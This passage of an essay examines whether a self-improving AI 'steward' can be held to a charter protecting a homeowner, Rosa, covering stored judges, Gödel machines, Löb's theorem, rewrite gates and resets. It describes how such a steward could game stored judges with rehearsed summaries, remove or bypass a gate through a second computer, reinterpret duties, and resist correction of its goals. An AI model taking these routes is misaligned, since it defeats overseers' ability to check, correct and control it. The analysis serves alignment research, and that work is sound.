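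Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that a court-like group of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistance could similarly settle what the night watchman's duties mean. Alternatively, the watchman could simulate a named panel of people and do what they would agree on. Unlike a stored judge, a living panel can go and look at the house in question, but its members have grown up in a world the watchman protects and perhaps shapes. The simulated panel seems the weakest option, because the watchman would run the simulation used to judge it. One commenter doubted that better judges would help much, since powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges even when such judges were available.

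Any judge's decision also depends on what the judge is told. Suppose that in 2130 the steward wants to demolish Rosa's house, and it starts a judge stored in 2040. It could tell the judge that a building with no human body inside is blocking a flood barrier that would protect 40,000 people. It could also say that it wants to destroy the home of a woman who refuses to leave, and whose mind now runs on a computer in the cellar. Both summaries are accurate. Finnveden and colleagues concede in a footnote that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible unless it includes every crucial fact. The steward could presumably leave out facts just as easily to make a terrible decision sound good.

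The steward could also rehearse if it had access to the stored judge, because she remembers nothing from one session to the next. It could privately try 5,000 accurate summaries on her, and if one in 500 led her to the ruling it wanted, it would find about ten that worked. At the official hearing, it could then give a different one of those ten to each of ten copies of the judge, and all ten would give that ruling. To prevent this, designers would have to seal the stored judge in hardware that the steward couldn't open or copy.

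Someone other than the steward therefore has to check the summary or write a competing one. Rosa's lawyer could brief the judge too, as in an ordinary court. The judge could ask for the original records, and a tamper-evident log would show whether anyone had edited them. But if the steward runs all the instruments that measure the river, the lawyer can't tell whether the flood risk is real. The judge could investigate for herself, perhaps for years, but learning about the new world would gradually make her less like the judge the drafters had stored.

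Finnveden and colleagues mainly asked whether an institution could keep its values if it wanted to. Their scheme seems well suited to that case, because such an institution has good reason to brief its judges honestly. It offers much less protection against a steward that wants a different answer.

### When in doubt, do nothing

If the judges can't agree, the steward could be required to leave things as they are. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution worried about drift could choose an option that is suboptimal but definitely not catastrophic. This works fairly well for prohibitions. If nobody knows whether Rosa's copy is a person, the steward may not delete it. The steward also gains less from clever reinterpretation, because it can't get permission to act just by raising a doubt.

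Doing nothing in unclear cases works badly as a rule for duties. A steward that has to supply every resident with electricity could question whether digital minds are residents, and then stop powering their computers. It is also unclear what would count as doing nothing, since keeping the power on takes constant work and cutting it off takes one switch. A better default would be to continue whatever service people were already receiving. Someone would also have to decide which cases were unclear. If the steward decided, it could declare that the charter clearly permitted whatever it wanted to do.

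Inaction would also do more harm as the world became less like the one the drafters knew. If 1% of the steward's decisions were unclear in the first decade and the share doubled every decade, it would reach 64% in the seventh. The steward could avoid this by preventing new kinds of cases from arising, for example by banning the copying of minds. Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which an institution halts technological and philosophical progress so that it never meets a dilemma it hasn't already considered. To enforce that, a steward would have to supervise every laboratory and perhaps philosophical discussion too, which is far more power than the drafters of a short charter would have meant to give it.

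## Can a system prove that its rewritten successor will keep the commitment?

Neyman's night watchman has to keep improving itself to stay ahead of every other system, and any steward would face the same pressure. Each improvement replaces some of the code that people verified. A successor is the system that results when an AI rewrites itself or builds its replacement. If the first steward keeps the charter but its successor doesn't, Rosa's protection lasts only until the first upgrade. People couldn't inspect thousands of upgrades written by a superintelligence, so the obvious idea is for each version to prove that the next one will keep the commitment.

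### A machine that proves each rewrite

The best-known design for a machine of this kind is more than twenty years old. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It works like this:

1. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which gives a number for how well things are going.
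2. The searcher works through pairs, each made up of a new program and a candidate proof.
3. It looks for a proof that switching to the new program now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching on.
4. When it finds one, it hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher.

The comparison in step 3 keeps the machine from adopting the first improvement it finds. Suppose the present code is worth 90 and the searcher has found a program worth 100. If further searching would find one worth 120, but the delay would subtract 5, then waiting is worth 115. There is no valid proof that switching now is better, so the machine waits. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available in this sense, provided the machine's axioms are consistent.

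The machine can change any part of itself. It can replace its utility function if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. It can also delete its proof searcher, and Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. A steward built this way might therefore give up proofs, but only after proving that this would serve its present goals.

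The machine also has to pass up every improvement it cannot prove useful, which may be nearly all of them for a complicated program in a messy world. People who build self-improving systems today have mostly dropped the proofs. *Gödel Agent*, by Yin, Wang and colleagues, takes its name and the idea of unrestricted self-rewriting from the machine, and describes an agent based on language models that improves itself without a fixed routine.

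Schmidhuber argues that one proof covers all later rewrites, because the value of switching depends on how the new version will rewrite itself. But that makes the proof much harder to find. If the new version will also act on proofs, the old version has to work out whether it can rely on proofs that nobody has written yet.

### Löb's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955, now called Löb's theorem. For any statement A, if such a system S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true", then S can prove A.

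The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If S proves L, then A." Logicians can build such sentences by coding statements as numbers. Suppose S proves the trust statement, "if S proves A, then A is true". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation formally. In words, it goes as follows:

1. Imagine that S proves L. Then S has proved "if S proves L, then A". Checking a proof is mechanical, so S can also prove that it proves L. Together these give a proof of A.
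2. S can follow that reasoning itself, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
3. Adding the trust statement, S proves "if S proves L, then A".
4. But that is exactly what L states, so S has now proved L.
5. S can check this proof too, so it proves "S proves L". With step 3, that gives A.

Blanket trust means accepting the trust statement for every A, including "0 = 1". A system with blanket trust in its own proofs can therefore prove that 0 = 1, and from there it can prove anything, such as that deleting Rosa's signature check takes nothing from her.

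Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this matters for a machine that rewrites itself. Suppose a steward acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants to install a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will do things the steward hasn't thought of. So it has to argue in general that the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe. If both use the same logic, the second step amounts to the claim that everything provable in the steward's own logic is true. A consistent steward can't prove that claim, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

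Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a more everyday version of the problem. A machine builds an assistant that reasons exactly as it does and asks it to look for a proof that some action is allowed. The assistant reports that it has found one, but the machine can't act on the report until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. This is only a nuisance for a single finished proof, and a gate like Rosa's would require the full check anyway. It is a serious problem when the proofs don't exist yet, as with a successor that will run for centuries.

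Ahrenbach shows that the derivation needs only a self-referring sentence and three standard rules, and that the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief satisfy all of them. One way to block the derivation is to drop a rule, such as the rule that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. This is reasonable when modelling human belief but less useful for a computer, because any system that can check its own proofs satisfies this rule regardless of what its designers want.

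### A weaker logic each time

The simplest way around this problem is for each generation to reason in a slightly weaker logic than the one before. If T0 is ordinary arithmetic, then T1 is T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, and T2 adds the same assumption about T1.

| Generation | Logic it uses | Proofs it can trust in general | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T2 | Those in T1 and T0 | One that uses T1 |
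| Second | T1 | Those in T0 | One that uses T0 |
| Third | T0 | None | None |

The first steward can now complete its argument. Its successor will act only when T1 proves an action safe, and T2 includes the assumption that whatever T1 proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because T2 makes that assumption about T1 and not about itself. The second steward approves the third in the same way. The third can't approve a fourth because it has no weaker logic of this kind to give it.

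Designers could start the steward at a higher level. If it rewrote itself daily for a century, it would need about 36,500 levels. But the designers would have to choose the number in advance, and when the levels ran out the steward would have to either stop improving or stop requiring proofs. Each generation would also reason in a weaker logic than the one before, even as it improved at everything else. For example, the first generation can prove that T1 contains no contradiction, but the second can't.

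Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described ways to avoid a last generation. In one, the chain of logics is endless, and each logic trusts the next on condition that a particular number does not encode a proof that set theory contradicts itself. The first generation checks one number, the second checks the next, and so on, each by a routine calculation. No logic in the chain can prove that all the checks will succeed, so none can rule out that the chain stops somewhere, and this is enough to escape Löb's theorem. The construction works, but its condition is an odd basis for trust because it has nothing to do with whether the successor reasons well. In another construction, every generation uses the same logic, but its guarantee for its successor covers one step fewer than its guarantee for itself. Designers must then write a time limit into the commitment, although they can leave its length unspecified.

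A system that trusts its successors' proofs too readily may postpone an obligation forever, which is called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a steward owes Rosa compensation, with no deadline, and may postpone payment whenever it can prove that it will pay later. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will either pay or prove that a later version will. It concludes that Rosa will be paid either way, so it postpones. Every later version reasons the same way, and Rosa is never paid. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed for one model based on formal logic that naive designs run into either this paradox or the Löbian obstacle. With a deadline, the steward would have to pay Rosa, because the version running on the last day could not postpone. Prohibitions are less vulnerable to the paradox because a breach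 happens at a definite moment.

Weaver's own solution replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and designers could let the machine with the assistant act on a proof that A is assertible. Letting it act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A, would not be enough. The machine might prove only that "either A is true or A is provable", which should also justify acting but isn't covered by that rule. Weaver also showed that if the underlying axioms of arithmetic are true, his system never proves a false arithmetical statement to be assertible.

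The drawback is that the system can't, in general, infer that an assertible statement is true. The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows why. The system can prove that this sentence is false. If it could also infer truth from assertibility, it could prove that the sentence is not assertible. That is what the sentence states, so the system would have proved it both true and false. For a similar reason, the system can't assume that every statement is either assertible or not. A steward using this logic could approve its successors indefinitely, but people would have to decide for themselves whether "assertible" is good enough for handing over Rosa's house.

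### Trusting without proof

People rarely rely on proof to trust each other, and perhaps machines needn't either. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to study which agents would leave their own decision rule unchanged. They say such a rule *tiles*, because it repeats over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

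Many familiar decision rules don't tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks for $10. If it lands tails, he pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). But after heads, an agent that considers only its present situation refuses, because paying would just lose it $10. Foreseeing this before the toss, the agent would want to rewrite its decision rule. An agent using Wei Dai's updateless decision theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite its rule.

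Demski and colleagues proved that an agent using the first version of Dai's theory never strictly prefers a self-modification to its best alternative, under these conditions:

- The world rewards what the agent does, whatever method it used to decide. Forcing a later response by a rewrite is worth exactly as much as making that response freely.
- Each rewrite fixes the response to one situation and can't force further rewrites.
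- The agent knows that its later choices will come from the same decision rule.
- Its choices in different situations don't need coordination that the rule fails to provide.
- It can judge how good its best later choice will be without knowing what that choice is.

Suppose today's steward could rewrite itself so that it must answer "wait" to a request from Rosa tomorrow, and that this is worth 70. By the first condition, freely answering "wait" tomorrow is also worth 70. Today's steward knows that tomorrow's steward will choose the best available answer, which is worth at least 70, so it gains nothing from the rewrite.

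The fourth condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it may press red both times. Such an agent would gain from a rewrite that made it plan both presses together.

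The last condition is even more demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They present their results as sketches and expect even the next improvements to be unrealistic. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem assumes a coherent prior (starting beliefs that obey the laws of probability) and logical omniscience (knowledge of everything that follows from those beliefs). A logically omniscient agent would immediately know the factors of every number and would not need to search for proofs.

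That paper weakens the last condition. If the agent misjudges its best later choice, it can overrate a rewrite by at most the same amount, and the error doesn't grow over time. For an agent that keeps learning, the average error then falls towards zero. The result still requires either that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in another, that the agent settles for less than the best result, or that it accepts an obligation to explore.

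Average error is the wrong measure for a right that a steward must never violate. Suppose an agent makes a serious misjudgment on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It makes 100 in the first 10,000 rounds (1%) and 1,000 in the first million (0.1%). The average approaches zero, but the misjudgments never stop, and the steward could delete Rosa's gate in any one of them. Requiring the agent to explore is also awkward when some actions must not be taken even once.

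### One property for every successor

All these constructions are meant to establish that a successor will reason well. Rosa needs only the narrower guarantee that every successor will send its requests through the gate, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of that.

In a simple example computer, memory slots 0 to 999 hold the gate. The steward's mind occupies the slots from 1,000 upwards and may rewrite itself there however it likes. Only the gate is connected to the ledger and to any motors. The processor lets the mind do three things: calculate with its own data, write to memory, and send the gate a request. The hardware blocks any write below slot 1,000.

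A proof that every action goes through the gate has to consider only those three operations. Calculating affects nothing outside the mind, writing can't alter the gate, and the gate checks every request. So every action goes through the same check, whatever program fills the upper slots. The proof doesn't depend on what the mind believes or which logic it uses, so it doesn't require blanket trust, and it covers every successor.

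What else the steward can prove depends on the check. If the gate adds up Rosa's payments and refuses any that would take the total above £200, the steward can prove by arithmetic that the payments that pass stay within the limit. If the gate instead accepts any program that comes with a formal proof of harmlessness, the steward can still prove that each of its successors' programs will have passed. But the guarantee that every program that passes is harmless depends on the checker's logic being sound, and Löb's theorem prevents a steward that uses the same logic from proving the logic sound in general. People can accept that guarantee on other grounds, much as the correctness proof for the Lean checker con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent.

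Engineers could even replace the gate by this method. Suppose the old gate adds up a month of payments for each request, and a faster one keeps a running total. Engineers would have to prove that the running total always equals the sum, so that the new gate approves exactly what the old one would have. The proof concerns two known programs, so nobody has to trust a future reasoner. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for the same approach in programming languages where a running program can inspect and change itself, and even change what its instructions mean. Amin argues that engineers can still prove properties of the whole system if every such change has to carry a proof.

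Schmidhuber's proof that each rewrite is the best available requires all the software to be modifiable, so it doesn't cover a steward with a fixed gate. Such a steward has to forgo any improvement that would require changing or removing the gate. That seems a small limitation for a system that could take Rosa's house.

The more serious weakness is that the proof covers only one computer. If the steward gets approval to buy parts and builds a second computer, a successor running on it has no gate in slots 0 to 999. To prevent this, the gate would have to count building or launching another system as an action, and recognise this even when the request describes something else. A check like that will sometimes be wrong. The proof also assumes that the hardware blocks the forbidden writes. Someone would have to check that assumption again for each new generation of chips, and after the first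 few generations the steward would probably be designing them.

### Would it want to keep the promise?

A gate has to withstand much less if the steward isn't trying to get around it. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its own goals. For example, a steward that wants more forests would not rewrite itself to want more car parks, because it judges the rewrite by what it wants now, and the rewritten version would build car parks where there could have been trees.

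*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion mathematically for an agent that rewrites itself only when it strictly gains from doing so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues then showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Their example is a chess program that gets a point for each win and discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with "score one point whatever happens". Suppose it wins 60% of its games now and would win 10% after replacing its goal.

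| Type of agent | How it judges the rewrite | Keeping the goal | Rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will still play as well | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, expecting to play badly | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, and may afterwards care only about staying switched on to keep collecting points. The ignorant agent sees no difference between rewriting its goal and keeping it, and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent serves its original goal just as well after any rewrite it makes, even if it chooses arbitrarily between equally good options. They warn that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, could become hedonistic if their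 designers overlook self-modification.

The result assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do. It doesn't stop the chess program from tampering with the software that reports who won. It also starts from a utility function that somebody wrote down, and nobody can identify such a function in a large neural network.

A perfectly realistic steward protects its goals, but the charter may not be one of them. Suppose its only goal is to prevent flood damage, and the gate stops it from digging across Rosa's land. It scores 80 with the gate in place and 100 without it. Removing the gate serves the goal without changing it, so the steward will remove the gate if it can. Each successor will inherit the flood goal and the same reason to remove the gate, so goal preservation works against Rosa.

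Now suppose the goal itself includes Rosa's right, so that the steward loses 50 points for each house it takes without consent. Taking Rosa's house scores 100 − 50 = 50, which is worse than 80, so the steward leaves the gate alone. It also has a reason to build successors that will do the same, because a successor without the penalty would take houses and lower the score under the steward's current goal. This is the best case for a built-in commitment, because the steward itself would help guard the gate.

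The result still depends on the numbers and on how the goal is worded. If the flood works were worth 200 points, taking the house would score 150 and the steward would take it. A sufficiently valuable project can outweigh the penalty. A steward whose goal is that *it* never takes a house could also build a separate machine that does. Demski and colleagues make the related point that a desirable property is unlikely to persist in isolation. Whether an agent will want to keep one depends on the rest of its design.

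A steward that has adopted the charter as its own goal will also protect the charter's mistakes. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist, because the correction makes things worse as judged by its current utility function. An agent built to revise its utility function as it learns may rewrite itself to stop learning. Rosa's consent rule went through five drafts, each fixing a fault in the one before. A steward that had adopted the third draft as its goal would have a reason to block the fourth.

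## Can a gate block every harmful rewrite and still allow improvement?

If people can't rely on a steward to want to keep its promise, they can add a rewrite gate, a separate check that every self-modification must pass before it takes effect. Unlike Rosa's gate, which judges single acts such as a transfer of her house, a rewrite gate judges a whole new version of the steward, which might then act for years. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are already moving from research prototypes to deployed systems.

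### One mistake in ten thousand

Suppose a gate accepts one harmful rewrite in 10,000, and over the centuries the steward proposes 100,000 harmful ones. On average, the gate accepts ten. The chance that it accepts none is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 100,000 times, or about one in 22,000. A lower error rate only delays the failure. If the gate accepts one harmful rewrite in a million, the chance that it accepts none is 90% over 100,000 harmful proposals, but again about one in 22,000 over ten million.

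The error rate therefore has to keep falling, fast enough that the sum of the rates stays finite. If a gate accepts the first harmful proposal with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, the third with probability 1/4 and so on, the chance that it rejects the first *N* is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which equals 1/(*N* + 1). That chance approaches zero as *N* grows, because the sum of the error rates grows without limit. If instead the rate for the *k*th proposal is 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1) (2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on), the rates never add up to more than 5%. The chance that any harmful rewrite ever gets through is then at most 5%, however many the steward proposes.

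Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this schedule to replace the proofs in Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine with statistical tests. Each new version has to beat the current one on fresh data, and the test gets stricter with every attempt. They simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusts its own numerical method. A quick check on its own let through a change for the worse in 76.5% of the runs. Their gate let through none, but it needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. (A test fixed at 5% did just as well there for slightly less, so the simulation is better evidence of the cost of strictness than of its benefit.)

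The other drawback is that the gate misses real improvements. In another of their calculations, a test limited to 512 observations detected a modest real improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level the schedule sets for the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test would have detected it less than 15% of the time at that level. A gate of this kind can keep accepting improvements indefinitely only if it gathers more and more evidence. Wu and colleagues also point out that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses, because it concerns an average score. A version could pass even if it demolished Rosa's house, as long as it served a million other households slightly better.

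### When good and harmful rewrites look alike

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate can meet two conditions over an endless series of proposed rewrites. The rates at which it accepts harmful rewrites must have a finite sum, so that the total risk stays bounded. The rates at which it accepts good rewrites must have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops. A gate can meet the first condition alone by rejecting everything, or the second alone by accepting everything.

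Scrivens starts with gates that measure some features of a rewrite and classify it as safe or harmful. If the two kinds overlap on those features, a threshold strict enough to block the harmful rewrites also blocks most of the safe ones. Suppose each rewrite gets a score, the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, and safe rewrites score one standard deviation higher on average. The table shows the best such a gate can do if people accept one expected mistake in total, with the risk spread evenly over all proposals.

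| Proposals | Permitted error rate | Share of good rewrites accepted | Number accepted if all are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0087% | 87 |

With the classifier, ten thousand times as many proposals yield less than ten times as many improvements. A gate that could prove half of the good rewrites safe would accept 500,000 of the million. Scrivens measured gaps of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three physical systems, and gaps that small would make the classifier's figures far worse.

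Under the impossibility theorem, the acceptance rate for good rewrites is at most *C* × δᵝ, where δ is the error rate, β is between 0 and 1, and *C* depends on how much good and harmful rewrites overlap. If the error rate for the *n*th proposal falls like 1/*n*ᵖ for any *p* > 1, the expected number of good rewrites that the gate ever accepts is finite. The theorem assumes that the overlap never disappears, that the mix of proposals stays the same, and that rewrites adjust continuous quantities. It has a gap for slower schedules such as 1/(*n* × (ln *n*)²), where the sum of the errors is still finite but the best classifier could in principle meet both conditions. The ceiling in the table still applies to every schedule.

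Scrivens proposes a gate that uses a safety margin to prove that rewrites are safe. Suppose a delivery drone with known settings always stays at least 2 metres from Rosa's wall, and engineers have proved that changing its settings by one unit moves its path by at most half a metre. The gate can then accept any new settings less than 4 units from the old ones, and no harmful rewrite will pass. This gate is still a yes-or-no rule, although Scrivens contrasts proving with classifying. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses information that separates harmful rewrites from safe ones. No rewrite of less than 4 units is harmful, so the overlap that the theorem assumes is missing.

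Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable numbers. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting level. All 50 changes tested inside the limit were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The limit also rested on an estimate, since Scrivens has proved limits only for up to 17,408 adjustable numbers. Even half a million accepted changes may not add up to much progress if they all stay close to the same starting point. To go further, engineers have to verify a new starting point and work out a new limit around it.

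### A program that does the opposite

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved a limit that has nothing to do with statistics. They call a gate sound if it never accepts a rewrite that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. Suppose a gate always gives an answer and its builders claim that it is both. Anyone who has the gate's code can propose a program that works like this:

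1. Run the gate on this program's own code.
2. If the gate accepts, do the job badly.
3. If the gate rejects, do the job well.

The gate is wrong about this program whichever answer it gives. Letting the gate use randomness doesn't help if it must be right at least two times out of three on every proposal. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists, and a proposer can learn a lot about the gate by watching what it accepts. A steward that can submit thousands of proposals would be good at this. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, because a human isn't a fixed program.

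The trick works only if programs have no time limit. Suppose the gate scores each candidate in a finite list by what it does within a fixed time. The gate can then run them all and choose one that scores higher than the present version. Checking the list takes longer than the time limit, so a candidate that runs the gate can't finish in time and scores nothing. Both guarantees hold again, but only for the time-limited score.

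That score can rise while the real one falls. Say a steward has ten duties to Rosa, and the gate counts how many it completes within a minute each. The first version performs all ten but takes two minutes on each, so it scores 0. Each later version brings one duty within the time limit and drops another. After five upgrades, without any cheating, the score has risen from 0 to 5 and the number of duties performed has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-evaluating with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss, but only after the steward had dropped some duties.

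### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem is the obstacle to banning code by its behaviour. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Consider a program that searches for an odd perfect number and demolishes Rosa's house if it finds one. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) The program is harmless exactly if no such number exists, so a gate that judged it correctly would settle a question that mathematicians have studied for centuries. A programmer could replace the search with any other computation and have the program demolish the house when that computation finishes. A gate that was always right could therefore tell whether any computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

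Writers on AI often draw too much from such theorems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* reasons from Gödel's and Turing's results that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no AI can be both fully general and verifiably safe. Whether a rewrite preserves safety is also a property of programs, so Rice's theorem applies to it. A second AI supervising the first would be just as hard to verify, and so would a third, much as each of Hobbes's judges needed another judge. Any test covers finitely many cases, so a program can pass them all and misbehave in the next. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

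All of this concerns judging every possible program correctly, which proof-carrying code doesn't attempt. Necula's checker would reject the program that looks for odd perfect numbers unless it came with a proof that Rosa's house was safe. The checker wouldn't need to know whether such a number exists. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AIs only from operations that engineers have already proved aligned, and requiring every run to end.

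Gumbau Mezquita answers that limiting AI to finite machines doesn't help, because no method can verify a property across all possible finite hardware. But people only need a proof about the next version, on a machine they know, before anyone switches it on. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a single fixed system can be checked in principle, although the check may take impossibly long, and that restricting the permitted rewrites avoids the theorem but gives up some self-improvement. These concessions narrow the paper's conclusion to the claim that a gate must sometimes refuse a good rewrite if it always returns a decision and never approves a harmful one.

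A fixed gate in hardware avoids the problem in another way. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a property that every program has, such as being unable to get past the gate on the example computer.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate requiring proof that each rewrite is an improvement misses infinitely many real improvements. Given unlimited time, a computer could list every improvement that can be proved in a given system, but no computer could list every real improvement.

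### Upgrades that leave a system unable to learn

Rewrites can also do damage that no rule about houses or savings would catch. Suppose a steward predicts floods by fitting a curve to ten years of records. A straight line misses most of the points, so the steward rewrites itself to allow one bend, then another, and each rewrite fits the records better. With enough bends, the curve passes through all ten points but predicts an implausible flood for the eleventh year.

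Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, proved a general version of this. A system is guaranteed to learn from a limited amount of data, wherever the data come from, if and only if the flexibility of all the models it could reach by rewriting itself is capped. They propose accepting a new version only if it beats the old one by a set margin on separate data and its flexibility stays under the cap. The margin also limits the number of upgrades. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error under the cap is 10%, and each upgrade must remove at least one percentage point, there can be at most 20 upgrades.

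The theorem concerns whether learning can be guaranteed for every possible source of data. Large neural networks often learn well with far more flexibility than this kind of theory recommends, so a system that exceeds the cap may still learn in practice. But the worry is reasonable for a steward. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on the result and points out that people correct AI systems largely by teaching them, so they can no longer correct a system that has rewritten itself until it doesn't learn from a limited number of corrections. A steward could still send every transfer through Rosa's gate after losing the ability to learn what she means by consent.

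Wang and colleagues add that a system seeking higher scores has a reason to weaken the checks, so the checks need protection too. Developers already do this on a small scale. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a language model, while every safeguard sits in parts that the agent can't modify. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that no changeable component should both propose a change and judge it. But it also reports that one saved checker, in a system called SEAR, was wrong about 91% of the later trial runs that it passed. A checker that nobody can change may therefore become useless as the system changes. Proof checkers are less prone to this problem because the rules of logic don't go out of date, though the specification might.

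### Who pays for the refusals?

Existing limits on rewriting can hold back improvement. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets an agent edit only the components on a list, and acknowledges that this can rule out useful but more invasive changes. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), Cai, Zhang and colleagues found that, for self-rewriting harnesses in general, the resources needed for verification and evaluation set the ceiling on performance, and that improvement may stall in practice.

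When the gate blocks a steward's improvements, the people it serves would be worse off. If the steward designed a version of itself that could detect cancers a year earlier but couldn't prove that version safe, some patients would die because it was blocked, and nobody would ever know which ones. The harm would be much smaller if the gate required proof only for a short list of prohibitions and left everything else to ordinary tests. The new version could then start work as soon as somebody had proved that it couldn't get around Rosa's gate, and a mistake in the tests would make it less accurate but wouldn't lose Rosa her house. The harm would be just as great as before for any improvement that requires changing the gate or the chips beneath it.

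A steward that improves only as fast as proofs allow might fall behind its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution doesn't have to be competitive. Since it can stop others from using more capable systems, it can take as long as it likes to understand its own. This seems right on Earth, but everyone else would have to wait too. Neyman's night watchman lets other AI systems advance only while they remain weaker than it is, so if proofs limit how fast the watchman improves, they also limit progress in any medicine or engineering that depends on stronger AI.

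The argument fails for rivals that the steward can't inspect. Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for alien civilizations, which might already be more powerful at first contact, and a distant human colony could pose a similar threat. If the steward starts out 100 times stronger than such a rival but improves by 1% a year because it waits for proofs, while the rival improves by 2%, the rival catches up in about 470 years. That is a short time for a guarantee meant to last as long as the civilization. Stopping progress altogether would be worse, since a civilization that never developed the means to leave Earth would eventually die with it.

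### Going back to a known state

Designers could instead stop changes from accumulating. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting AI systems to a state that people or other AI systems have tested thoroughly. Software is easy to reset, and frequent resets give each system less time to stray and let testers concentrate on what happens between resets.

Resets shorten a lapse but don't prevent it. Suppose each day of learning has a one-in-10,000 chance of turning the steward against the charter. Without resets, it has about a 31% chance of turning within ten years. Resetting it every night keeps the chance that it is hostile on any particular day at one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one hostile day in ten years is still about 31%. One day is enough to knock down a house, which a reset can't rebuild, or to disable the mechanism that performs the resets. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement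 in Physical AI* similarly points out that returning a robot to an earlier version restores only the state of its computer.

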